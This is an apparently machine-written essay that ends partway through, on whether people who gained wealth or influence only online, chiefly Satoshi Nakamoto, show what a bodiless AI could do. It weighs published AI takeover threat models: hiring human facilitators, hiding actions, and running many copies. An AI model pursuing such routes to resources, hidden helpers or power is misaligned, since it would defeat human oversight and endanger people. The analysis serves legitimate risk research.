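# People who gained wealth or influence only through the internet, as evidence of what AI could do

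## The argument and who has made it

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often meet the objection that a computer program has no body. It cannot carry a weapon, repair a power line or walk into a bank, so it seems to need people for anything that happens away from a computer. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post from 2023, gives the popular version of the objection, that computers cannot hurt us because they have no arms or legs. A common answer is that some people have made fortunes, run markets, held jobs or influenced crowds under much the same restriction, while the people they dealt with knew them only online.

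The lower-bound argument is the claim that an AI could achieve at least what a remote-only human has achieved. A remote-only human is someone whose dealings with others in some venture all took place through the internet. Such a person's customers, employers or followers received only text, code, pictures, sound or money, all of which an AI with an internet connection can send. An AI at least as skilled as the person should therefore be able to get at least as far. Each human success is used as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not how likely it is. The AI is usually an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or a cryptocurrency wallet.

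The argument depends on modern conditions. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), a long essay on AI risk, points out that a small datacentre running an advanced AI could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and might not achieve much in seventeenth-century London either. The risk arises in a society where people can rent computing power fairly anonymously and conduct much of their personal life through digital media, because an AI can pass for a human there.

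### From Satoshi Nakamoto to the remote worker

An early version of the argument appears in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers to the idea of an AI far more intelligent than any human. Alexander considers the objection that such a system would be only one program in one supercomputer, like a lone human among lions who, however clever, has no raw materials to build with and gets torn to shreds. He answers that a superintelligence would have human civilisation around it to manipulate, socially or technically. His technical example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who he says turned one post on an internet forum into a fortune of billions. He calls Nakamoto a "lower-bound on how bad superintelligent programmers with Internet access can be".

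Alexander pairs Nakamoto with Hitler, his lower bound for persuasion. The comparison is poor, because Nakamoto dealt with others online, while Hitler spoke in halls and rose through a party whose members met him. Nintil also objects that Hitler's success depended on much besides oratory. He could have been stopped if he had blundered or his opponents had made better moves, and he drew on a national humiliation that he shared with his audience. Nintil argues that no amount of persuasive skill would have won Germany over to an arbitrary cause.

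Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case in 2022 without assuming superhuman intelligence. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, assumes an AI with roughly human abilities that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. It asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Anyone who finds this worrying, Karnofsky argues, should also worry about a large population of disembodied AIs. Because the attackers are on another planet, they have every human skill but can't physically act on Earth. However, this is a thought experiment that isn't based on a real case, and much of its force comes from the size of the population.

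A year later, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, also used the phrase "lower bound" in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that people may be unable to describe how a much more intelligent AI would take over, just as a chess player cannot say how a far stronger program will win. Shulman replied that a weaker player can still know that strong ones accumulate a good position and later convert it into captures. Similarly, people can name the channels open to an AI, such as hacking or bargaining with human factions, and ask how much leverage it would have if it did these things at least as well as effective human politicians. Shulman called that level a lower bound. It is a lower bound on the AI's skill, but politicians use their skill largely in person, so we cannot tell from their careers how much of it would still work through a screen.

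In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill humanity. Their online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, has the most compact statement of the argument, which is that an AI that can use the internet directly can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer, and could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people to do the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people might readily help an AI, citing the reaction when OpenAI turned off ChatGPT-4o, which tended to flatter its users. So many users demanded it back that some OpenAI researchers were surprised, even though the model had not been trying to recruit anyone.

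In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly as a system with every interface that a remote worker has, including audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei considers the lack of a body the best counterargument to the claim that millions of copies of such a system could seize control of the world. He replies that the AIs could commandeer or build robots, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

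That last observation is true, but people who act for a stranger usually have more to rely on than the stranger's messages, such as a registered company, an enforceable contract or a bank that has checked someone's passport. A newcomer who exists only online has to borrow these things, fake them or do without.

The argument changed between 2016 and 2026. Alexander offered a human case as evidence of what an AI might do. Karnofsky and Amodei instead assume that the AI can do what a remote human can, which leaves open how much a remote human can do. None of the three examines at length what people have done remotely.

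### What a body supplies

The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the objection in a stronger form in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023). Lee argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard did not build one alone and take power with it, but drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people over six years, and when the bombs were ready, President Truman, rather than the physicists, decided how to use them.

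Lee's second point is that an AI would have trouble gaining people's trust. People trust old friends more than strangers and find a conversation in person more persuasive than a call or an email, but an AI would have no friends or family and could never meet anyone. Lee allows that it might trick some gullible people out of money or confidential information. But it would need co-conspirators who help for months or years and hide the work from those close to them, and Lee finds it hard to imagine an AI inspiring that kind of loyalty in many people. Human cases can at least partly test this claim, since a person who has never met any of his associates faces the same difficulty.

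Patel put a narrower problem to Shulman, which was that opening a bank account takes a physical person. A bank account is an example of an offline input, meaning anything a remote case depended on that needed a body, a legal identity or a physical place. Banks, exchanges and employers often require such inputs through an identity check, which is a test of who someone is, such as documents or a face scan. Shulman answered that one can contact people electronically, including criminals, and hire them under false appearances. A person who supplies an offline input for someone acting remotely is a facilitator. A facilitator who receives stolen money and passes it on through their own account is a money mule.

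Most defenders of the argument rely on human facilitators. Karnofsky imagines allies renting servers and acquiring property, so that an "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people and the authorities would have trouble detecting it. In one of Nintil's scenarios, the AI poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance and hires an assistant to represent the company where someone must appear in person. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. These writers accept that some tasks require a physical presence, but they think other people can provide it. It therefore matters how easily a remote stranger can find such helpers, how long they stay, and what they do when the police arrive.

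Shulman told Patel that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a nation-scale military, but would open up a set of quiet, illicit options. As an example of such theft, he cited the government of North Korea, which steals money from around the world by hacking, with capabilities he called puny beside those of the United States or China. North Korea is a real precedent for theft at a distance, but a weaker one for an actor without a body, because its hackers are backed by a state with its own territory and officials.

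In 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, made a broader objection. Ball argued that taking over the world involves too many steps that require capital, dealings with complex systems that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict, knowledge that people deliberately hide, and procedures with built-in human oversight. Ball's confidence rests on the combination of these four obstacles. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* quotes the central passage and responds to the obstacles one at a time, arguing for instance that AI systems have already acquired money and that spies and careless employees give away secrets all the time. Another reply, *what if superintelligence is just weak*, argues that an AI would only need to be better than humans to win, not all-powerful.

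Addressing the obstacles one by one does not really answer an argument about their combination. People who worked only remotely don't settle that argument either, because none of them was trying to take over the world. Their cases are still evidence about two of the four obstacles, because they had to raise capital from people who could not see them and get past checks that other people ran.

### Crime bosses in prison

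Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could gain outside help from its users, and in the supplement they compare this to "the human crime bosses who ran their empires from behind bars". They name no cases, but some prisoners have directed large organisations by message while living under guard, unable to leave and meeting few people. The lack of a body might not prevent an AI from doing the same.

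Crime bosses who run organisations from prison are decent evidence that someone can keep control of an organisation from a distance, but poor evidence that a stranger could build one that way, as an AI acting on its own would have to. A boss has usually built the organisation in person before going to prison. His lieutenants take messages from the cell seriously because they have known him for years, have shared risks with him and have seen what happens to people who disobey. Gangs that formed inside prisons are hardly an exception, since their founders lived side by side. A prisoner also has visitors, relatives and a name that others can verify.

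A related reply has the same weakness. *Memetic Judo #2*, a compendium of ways an AI without a body could act, credits Karl von Wendt with the remark that if such an AI could not significantly change the world, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade another country alone. The comparison shows that power does not depend on a person's own physical strength. But a dictator has generals who have met him, and he reached office through years of dealing with people face to face.

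Conquerors and revolutionaries are even less like the remote case. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for the dangers of superintelligence, describes how Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred Spaniards, and how the Bolsheviks took over Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations in October 1917. These episodes support the view that a small, well-organised group can overpower a much larger society, but in both cases the group was armed and physically present.

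### What to ask of each case

Remote-only humans are a better match for a disembodied AI because they started their ventures, as well as ran them, through a screen. Nintil imagines an AI only as persuasive as the best human con artist and still finds impressive precedents. OlympusDAO, a cryptocurrency project started by an anonymous founder called Zeus, once had a market capitalisation of more than a billion dollars. QAnon, a political movement that the essay likens to a cult, grew out of an anonymous person's posts. But Nintil argues that QAnon happened because certain ideas met the right circumstances, and that even a superintelligence very probably could not have predicted that this story would spread as it did. The fact that anonymous founders have had such effects does not mean that anyone can produce them at will.

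Famous cases cannot establish the base rate, which is the share of all attempts of a given kind that succeed, because little is written about people who launched coins nobody bought or wrote posts nobody read. Judging the odds from successes alone, because failures go unseen, is called survivorship bias.

How much a case proves, even as an existence proof, depends on three details: what the person gained, which offline inputs the venture needed and who supplied them, and how it ended. A fortune on paper differs from money that someone has spent, and an audience differs from followers who do as they are told. If a facilitator received the parcels or lent a passport, the case shows what a remote person can do with an accomplice on the spot, which is a smaller claim than the argument usually makes. Some ventures last until their founders choose to leave, while others end when an investigator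 connects a screen name to an address. If the authorities soon recover the gain, the case supports only modest predictions about AI.

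## What a human precedent can and cannot prove

The lower-bound argument starts from what one person did and ends with what an AI could do. Four premises connect the two. Let O be some outcome, such as a fortune of a certain size:

1. A human reached O through the internet.
2. The AI has at least that person's relevant abilities.
3. The AI has at least that person's access, offline inputs included.
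4. The world responds no worse to the AI than it did to the person.

Together they imply that an AI could reach O. Short versions of the argument usually include only the human case and the AI's abilities, so the reader has to supply the premises about access and response.

If no human has achieved an outcome using only the internet, nobody has shown that the internet is enough to achieve it. Karnofsky's thought experiment about attackers on another planet has no such human case to support it. Some cases also look remote but weren't entirely. If a founder met his first investors over dinner and dealt with everyone else by email, his success doesn't show that the internet alone is enough, because the dinners may have contributed.

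The premise about abilities is hard to check because it is rarely clear which abilities mattered. An AI may write better code than Satoshi Nakamoto did and still lack whatever made Bitcoin's first readers take the idea seriously. If Nakamoto succeeded mainly through a sense of what people were ready for, comparing programming skill would not show whether an AI could do the same.

People who do business online usually have a passport, a bank account and somewhere to live, even if customers know them only by a screen name. This access is easy to overlook because most of them had it before they started. An AI that can earn money but cannot hold or spend it has not matched what these people did.

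An AI may also get a worse response than a person did, for reasons unrelated to its skill. Bitcoin had almost no competitors when it launched, while an equally good cryptocurrency launched today would compete with thousands. Banks and online platforms tighten their rules after a well-known fraud, so a successful trick may stop working once it becomes well known. Some people who would deal with a pseudonymous stranger would refuse to deal with a machine, though the users who demanded ChatGPT-4o back suggest that others might prefer one.

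### Possible and probable

Someone who says that an AI could do what a remote-only human did may mean that the channel is enough to bring about O, that an AI could reach O, or that an AI probably would. A human precedent alone supports only the first claim, that messages, code and payments sent over the internet can bring about O, given the offline inputs the person had. To conclude that an AI could reach O, one also needs the premises about ability, access and response, and to conclude that it probably would, one needs to know how often such attempts succeed.

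The human case sets a lower bound on the AI's chance of reaching O, but a single success shows only that this bound is above zero. If an AI exactly matches a successful founder in ability and access, and the world treats it the same way, it has the same chance of success as the founder had, which may have been tiny. If 10,000 equally able people tried the same thing and one got rich, the AI's chance is about 1 in 10,000.

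A person who succeeds at several unrelated ventures in a row probably had a good chance at each, and an AI that matched that person would probably have one too. One famous success doesn't support the same inference, because of survivorship bias.

The largest outcomes have no past cases from which to calculate odds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, puts them at 10 to 20 percent, but says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

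### Ten thousand attempts

Something that can try many times can be likely to succeed at least once, even if each attempt has only a small chance. Suppose each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000, that chance is about 63%.

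Now suppose that every attempt uses the same method, which has only a 1% chance of being viable. If it is viable, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If it isn't, every attempt fails, however many are made. A single attempt still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, as before, but 10,000 attempts now have only about a 1% chance of producing any success.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success, independent attempts | Chance of at least one success, shared method |
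|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

On average, 10,000 attempts produce one success, whether they are independent or share a method. Independent attempts usually produce one or two successes. Attempts that share a method have a 99% chance of producing none and a 1% chance of producing about a hundred. The odds of a single attempt are the same in both cases, so nobody could use them to tell which case applies.

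*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper about getting the most out of a language model on a fixed budget, gives the general formula. When p varies, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over the values p might take. In the shared-method example, p is 0 with probability 99% and 0.01 with probability 1%. For two or more attempts, any such spread in p makes total failure more likely than if p were fixed at its average.

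The effect is milder when no method is hopeless but some are very unlikely to work. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems can fall much more slowly if enough of them have a near-zero chance of success on a single attempt. For instance, if the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one attempt fails half the time and ten attempts all fail about 9% of the time, compared with only 0.1% if every problem had a 50% chance.

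An AI could divide its attempts among many methods. Suppose it split 10,000 attempts equally among 100 unrelated methods, each with a 1% chance of being viable. If each attempt at a viable method had a 1% chance of success, the AI would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of copies therefore matters less than the number of different methods they try.

### How alike the copies are

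Copies of one model are likely to favour the same methods, because the same training gave them the same knowledge and blind spots. Thousands of copies told to make money might well start the same business and pitch it in nearly the same words. They would differ because text generation is partly random and because each copy would meet different circumstances.

Running a model repeatedly on the same test tasks gives some idea of how much that randomness affects its results. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 desktop computer tasks. The model completed 87.2% of the tasks in an average run and 88.0% in at least one of the five, so four extra attempts added less than one percentage point. On 48 of the 50 tasks, it got the same score every time.

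Other tests found more variation. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests models on aircraft emergency procedures, running each task three times. In 30.6% of the 876 pairings of a model with a task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Some of the failures were slips. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps omitted in a failed run were ones the same model carried out in another run of the same task. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, scored the agreement between repeated runs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. DeepSeek's model scored 0.66 and Google's Gemini 0.69, while GPT and Claude, tested on fewer problems, varied more.

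Repetition helped most in *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets planning and optimisation problems like those companies face. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 1 of the 34 hard tasks in every one of its three runs, but it solved 11 at least once. Repeated attempts can help when a task is near the limit of what a model can do, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro never solved the other 23.

Mixing different models would help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates errors caused by the training data from errors caused by randomness in the learning process. It concludes that running many models on hard inputs gives false security unless they learned from independent data. The paper is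 about using several models as a safeguard, but its reasoning applies equally to an AI that runs many copies of itself so that one might succeed.

People aren't fully independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. A crowd of 10,000 human entrepreneurs therefore also has fewer than 10,000 independent chances, though probably more than the same number of copies of one model would have.

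*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that how similar models look depends on the baseline they are compared with. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance alone, and on more if some questions are harder than others. Agreement that comes from the questions can therefore be mistaken for similarity between the models. For repeated attempts, though, the cause makes little difference. If 10,000 copies all fail, the result is the same whether the task was nearly impossible or they all made the same avoidable mistake.

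Benchmark tasks also have solutions, but a scheme for making money may have no way to succeed. We therefore can't infer from a model's consistency on those tasks how many of its business ideas would attract a customer.

### From wealth to power

A human precedent is evidence only for the outcome that the person reached. Someone who made a fortune online has shown that an AI might make one too, but not that anyone can control a country that way. The money would still have to buy things that lead to control, and each of those steps needs its own evidence.

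In Understanding AI, Lee objects that a rogue AI would start without manpower, infrastructure or natural resources. Lee attributes humanity's power to large societies of specialists. A modern human sent back 100,000 years could not dominate a Neanderthal tribe, even with expert knowledge of weapons, because he would starve or be killed before he could make a gun. An AI would also depend on the people who repair power lines, cables and servers. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, Lee writes, the internet would soon stop, and so would any AI that relied on it.

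Hackers have had physical effects from a distance, but mostly brief ones. Lee asked a security researcher for the most important cases of the previous 15 years. The researcher named a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, an attack that cut power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and a ransomware attack that shut an American fuel pipeline for several days in 2021. Lee concludes that attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging would still be a nuisance rather than a threat to humanity's existence. That seems to understate the danger, since 100 attacks at once could do far more harm than the same number spread over years, although being able to disrupt a power grid is still far from being able to run one.

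Lee returned to the subject in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Lee argues that a small advantage in intelligence can decide a chess game because the players start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. Lee adds that wealth and fame matter at least as much as intelligence in politics. This partly supports the opposing view, because people have acquired both online. But politicians can use their wealth and fame to stand for office, which neither a pseudonym nor an AI can do.

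Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who calls AI a "normal technology", argued in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems gain real-world power only through choices that people and institutions make.

Human precedents show even less about whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team examined whether an AI could do so through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. They found extinction possible but immensely challenging. An AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, take control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. People who gained wealth or influence only through the internet are evidence mainly about the persuading and hiding. They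 always had a functioning society around them, so their cases can't show whether an AI could operate without one.

Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that AIs could make up for their lack of resources with numbers. He bases his estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing power a human-level AI would need. He assumes that such a system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running it takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number might soon reach billions.

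The arithmetic of repeated attempts barely weakens this reply, because Karnofsky's copies mostly divide up work rather than each making a separate attempt at the same thing. A million copies that each write a different part of a program get more done than one copy, however alike they are, and their similarity may even make them easier to coordinate. But the reply also goes beyond the human precedents, since no human who worked only remotely ever had 300 million skilled colleagues with the same aim.

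A critic of the 2036 scenario, writing on an online forum, doubted that anyone could put so many AIs to use so quickly. A manager with a million new staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy before the staff could do much. New physical products need prototypes, factories, trials and regulatory approval, and the first developer might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up. The critic also calculated that the training run would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output, although computing keeps getting cheaper.

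The critic expected governments to fund such a project and treat it as a military race. Governments might then build guarded research sites with their own power supply, which would give the AIs the secure headquarters that Karnofsky imagines them acquiring through human allies. The critic still found a takeover plausible and thought it would not require hundreds of millions of copies, so these objections count more against Karnofsky's timetable than against his conclusion.

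Lee and Karnofsky disagree more deeply about whose side the other AIs would take. Lee expects people to have help from AIs nearly as good as the rogue one, so he asks whether the best AI would be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs offers no protection if they all have goals different from ours and are willing to work together. Human precedents don't help settle this disagreement, because none of the people who gained wealth or influence only through the internet had to deal with AIs that might have joined either side.

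### A poll on a ten-step takeover

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, used a series of Twitter polls to find out at which step people thought an AI takeover would fail. He asked his followers to imagine a hostile superintelligence that was loose on the internet, faster and smarter than any human, and able to copy itself. To keep the plan simple, he assumed it would not use new technology or improve its own intelligence. The AI would get money and pay or persuade people to act for it in the world. It would then stop rival superintelligences from existing, gather more power, and repeat these steps as needed. People would notice but fail to shut it down. Finally, its human allies would take control, and the AI would automate the infrastructure it needed and kill everyone.

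Few respondents doubted that the AI could make money or hire people, both of which humans have done entirely remotely. The most common objection was to stopping rival superintelligences, which 48.6% thought would probably fail and 43.7% thought would probably work. Many also doubted that the AI could build up enough power for a takeover, even when asked to assume that it had no rivals left. About a third thought humanity would survive even after the AI controlled the world and had automated its infrastructure. Overall, 34.1% thought the plan was more likely than not to succeed, and 49.1% thought it was not.

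These figures are weak evidence even about opinion. The respondents followed Mowshowitz on Twitter and chose to take part, and he says the polls reveal little about the average person's views. Respondents also seem to have ignored the instruction to assume that earlier steps had worked. Roughly the same 30% rejected each of the last five steps, which suggests they were rejecting the whole scenario. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so opinions about one are a poor guide to what it could do.

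The polls do show why the odds of a long plan are hard to calculate. Ten independent steps that each work 90% of the time will all work only 35% of the time, which is part of the appeal of Ball's argument that a takeover needs too many difficult steps. But the steps in one agent's plan are not independent. An AI skilled enough to get rich is more likely to be good at hiring people, and the money makes hiring easier. Assuming independence can therefore understate the danger when applied to the steps of a plan, though it can overstate the danger when applied to copies of a model.

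### Why people do not do it already

Some people gave Mowshowitz an objection that reverses the lower-bound argument. They reasoned that if humans could do the things in the plan, some would have done them. Since nobody has, they concluded that an AI could not do them either.

Mowshowitz replied that the AI would be faster and better coordinated than any human group, would combine more skills, and would be harder for its opponents to attack. He also said that people seldom try to seize power, even where it looks possible, because most lack the skill or the time, cannot get enough allies to work together reliably, fear retaliation, and do not want power very much.

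The absence of a precedent cannot prove that something is impossible, since everything people have done was once unprecedented. How strong the evidence is depends on how many people have tried. Millions of people want to get rich online, so if none ever had, that would suggest it can't be done. Far fewer have tried to take over a country using only the internet, so their lack of success is weaker evidence.

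Not all of Mowshowitz's reasons apply to an AI. Lack of time or desire would not hold back the AI in his scenario, but retaliation might, especially if it still depended on people for electricity and hardware. He is puzzled that people do not exploit the modern world's weaknesses much more often. One reader answered that anyone who expects far more attacks than occur must be missing something major, and said they had the same problem. The missing factor might also protect us against an AI, or it might be a human limitation that an AI would not share.

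## Pseudonymous founders and software developers

People can judge software without knowing who wrote it, so programming suits someone who wants to stay unknown. Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin under a pseudonym. "Chef Nomi" started the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, and "Jia Tan" became a maintainer of a small program that many Linux systems rely on. Each name may stand for one person or several, and nobody has proved who was behind any of them.

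### Satoshi Nakamoto

Bitcoin is a currency without a bank. Computers around the world keep copies of a shared record of payments, called the blockchain, and anyone may join them. Nakamoto set out the idea in a paper in 2008 and launched the software in January 2009. *Bitcoin's black swan event* (Roberts, 2024) describes how Nakamoto posted on the early Bitcoin forums and regularly emailed other developers until 2011, then fell silent, except to deny a 2014 news story that claimed to have found Bitcoin's inventor. One early developer later had to give a British court hundreds of these emails. Alexander's version, in which one forum post became a fortune, leaves out more than two years of work with volunteers who could read the paper and run the program for themselves.

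The fortune came from mining. Computers on the network compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of payments to the blockchain and receives newly created coins. In the early years, each block earned 50 coins, few people competed for them, and a coin traded for less than a dollar.

Nakamoto needed very little offline input to do this. Early mining took a computer, electricity and an internet connection, and no bank or employer had to approve anything. The coins became valuable after Nakamoto had left, because other people, who had legal identities and offices, built exchanges, companies and eventually investment funds around them. An AI that repeated everything Nakamoto did would still need many such people to take up its idea.

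### How many coins Nakamoto has

The blockchain does not record who mined a block, but the early software left clues. To mine a block, a computer tries one number after another, called nonces. When it runs out of nonces, it adds one to a second counter, the extranonce, and starts again. In 2013 the researcher Sergio Demian Lerner noticed that the original software did not reset the extranonce to zero after each block, so on a graph of the extranonce against time, blocks from the same miner form a rising line. One line is much steeper than the others. It starts at Bitcoin's first block, occasionally restarts from zero, and contains about 22,000 blocks. Lerner named the miner behind it Patoshi. At 50 coins a block, Patoshi mined about 1.1 million bitcoin.

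Lerner later found a separate mark on the same blocks and explained it in Bitslog's *The return of the deniers and the revenge of Patoshi* (2019). The last byte of a nonce can take any value from 0 to 255, but in Patoshi's blocks it is always between 0 and 9 or between 19 and 58, which is about a fifth of the possible values. A miner who tries only a fifth of the nonces runs out of them five times as fast, which explains the steep line.

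The mark also gives a second way to count Patoshi's blocks. Of the first 50,000 blocks, about 27,700 have a nonce in Patoshi's range. Suppose Q thousand of the 50,000 are Patoshi's, and a fifth of the others fall in the range by chance. Then Q + (50 − Q)/5 = 27.7, which gives about 22,000 blocks, the same as the count from the graph.

A third test compares the blocks' timestamps. Each block records the time on its miner's computer, and because clocks disagree, a block sometimes has an earlier time than the block before it. Lerner found 694 of these reversals among the first 50,000 blocks. None was between two Patoshi blocks, although Patoshi mined 43% of the total. If the reversals were random, more than 100 would have been between two Patoshi blocks. The most likely explanation is that all of Patoshi's blocks took their time from one clock. Bitcoin Institute's *Sergio Demian Lerner* reports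 that researchers at Reykjavik University have since confirmed the unusual nonces in a peer-reviewed study.

Identifying Patoshi as Nakamoto is a further inference, but a reasonable one, since Patoshi was mining from the first block, before Bitcoin had any other known users. Estimates of the total differ. Bitslog's *Satoshi's Fortune* (2013) put it at 980,000 coins, and the forensics firm Chainalysis told Roberts 1.124 million. BitMEX Research arrived at about 700,000, though it calls its own analysis weak. A critic who writes as nullc has argued for closer to 200,000, but has not accounted for the evidence from the nonces or the clocks.

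The attribution is least certain just after Patoshi's counter restarts, because its line then crosses those of other miners. This mattered in December 2026, when coins from four blocks on the standard list of Patoshi's blocks moved for the first time since 2009. In *These Patoshi moves are probably not Satoshi*, Tomlin (2026) examined one of these blocks and found its counter at 113, which fits another miner's line, while Patoshi's would have been at about 68. Tomlin concludes that the coins probably belonged to someone else. The analytics firm Arkham corrected the label that had started a rumour that Nakamoto was back, according to a Korean news report by 채 (2026), *블록 30,178 논란…카이로스 리서치 ‘패토시 집합에 없다’, 아캄 라벨 흔들렸다*. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported that customers of the betting site Polymarket were still arguing over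 whether the move counted as Nakamoto's.

The value of the holding swings widely. At bitcoin's peak in October 2025, 1.1 million coins were worth about $139 billion, enough to make Nakamoto the twelfth-richest person in the world, according to a Chinese essay, 虎嗅网's *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026). A year later, Hindustan Times' *Satoshi Nakamoto* (2026) put the fortune at $89 billion. AFP's *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) reported that a coin traded at $49,581 on December 4, 2026. At that price, the same holding would be worth about $55 billion.

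Nobody could turn the coins into that much money, because trying to sell a million of them would push the price down. As far as anyone can tell, Nakamoto has hardly tried. Lerner calculated that 99.9% of Patoshi's blocks were unspent in 2019, compared with 10% of everyone else's, and the remaining 0.1% is no bigger than his margin for mislabelled blocks. The owner may be dead or may have lost the keys, the secret numbers needed to spend the coins. Seth Ginns, a crypto investor, told Roberts he guessed that Nakamoto has other early wallets that nobody has linked to the name, and has quietly given those coins to family. Even if that is right, nobody has used the million coins to hire a helper or rent a server. Nakamoto is a precedent for getting the world to adopt an idea and for becoming rich on paper, but the case doesn't show what an unknown founder could buy with such a fortune.

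### Who Nakamoto was

The latest attempt to identify Nakamoto, *My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery* (Carreyrou and Freedman, 2026), appeared in the New York Times in April 2026 and named Adam Back. Back is a British computer scientist who invented Hashcash, a forerunner of Bitcoin, and now runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream. The newspaper compared Nakamoto's writing with 134,308 posts to the mailing lists of the Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. Unchained reports that Back shared 67 of Nakamoto's 325 hyphenation errors, nearly twice as many as the next candidate. Carreyrou told NPR (2026) that "now we know it's Adam Back".

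Few others are as sure. Back denies being Nakamoto and, according to Brave New Coin, says he wrote so much on those lists that an analysis was bound to find matches. Fortune's crypto editor (2026) thinks confirmation bias led the Times astray. Schneier (2026), in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, found the article convincing but noted that it was written to convince, and declined to take a side. According to 虎嗅网, earlier studies of Nakamoto's style pointed to other people. One study gave a high ranking to Craig Wright, an Australian who says he invented Bitcoin. In 2024 the High Court in London found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale and was not Nakamoto.

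The best evidence would be a new message signed with one of Nakamoto's original keys, and nobody has produced one. In a few years even such a message may not be conclusive, because someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could work out Nakamoto's keys from public data and sign as Nakamoto. 虎嗅网 cites a March 2026 estimate by Google researchers that breaking the cryptography Bitcoin uses would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is about a twentieth of earlier estimates.

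The uncertainty about Nakamoto's identity weakens the case as a precedent. Nakamoto was a remote-only human only if the first recruits were dealing with a stranger. Roberts favours the theory that the programmer Nick Szabo created Bitcoin while working closely with the cryptographer Hal Finney, who received the first payment Nakamoto sent. If that theory is right, the first person to receive a bitcoin was already involved in the project, and the favourite example of the lower-bound argument began among colleagues. Finney was running in a race at a time when Nakamoto was sending emails, which is evidence that Finney did not act alone as Nakamoto but is consistent with a partnership.

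### Chef Nomi

Bitcoin took years to become valuable. SushiSwap attracted a fortune in deposits in under two weeks.

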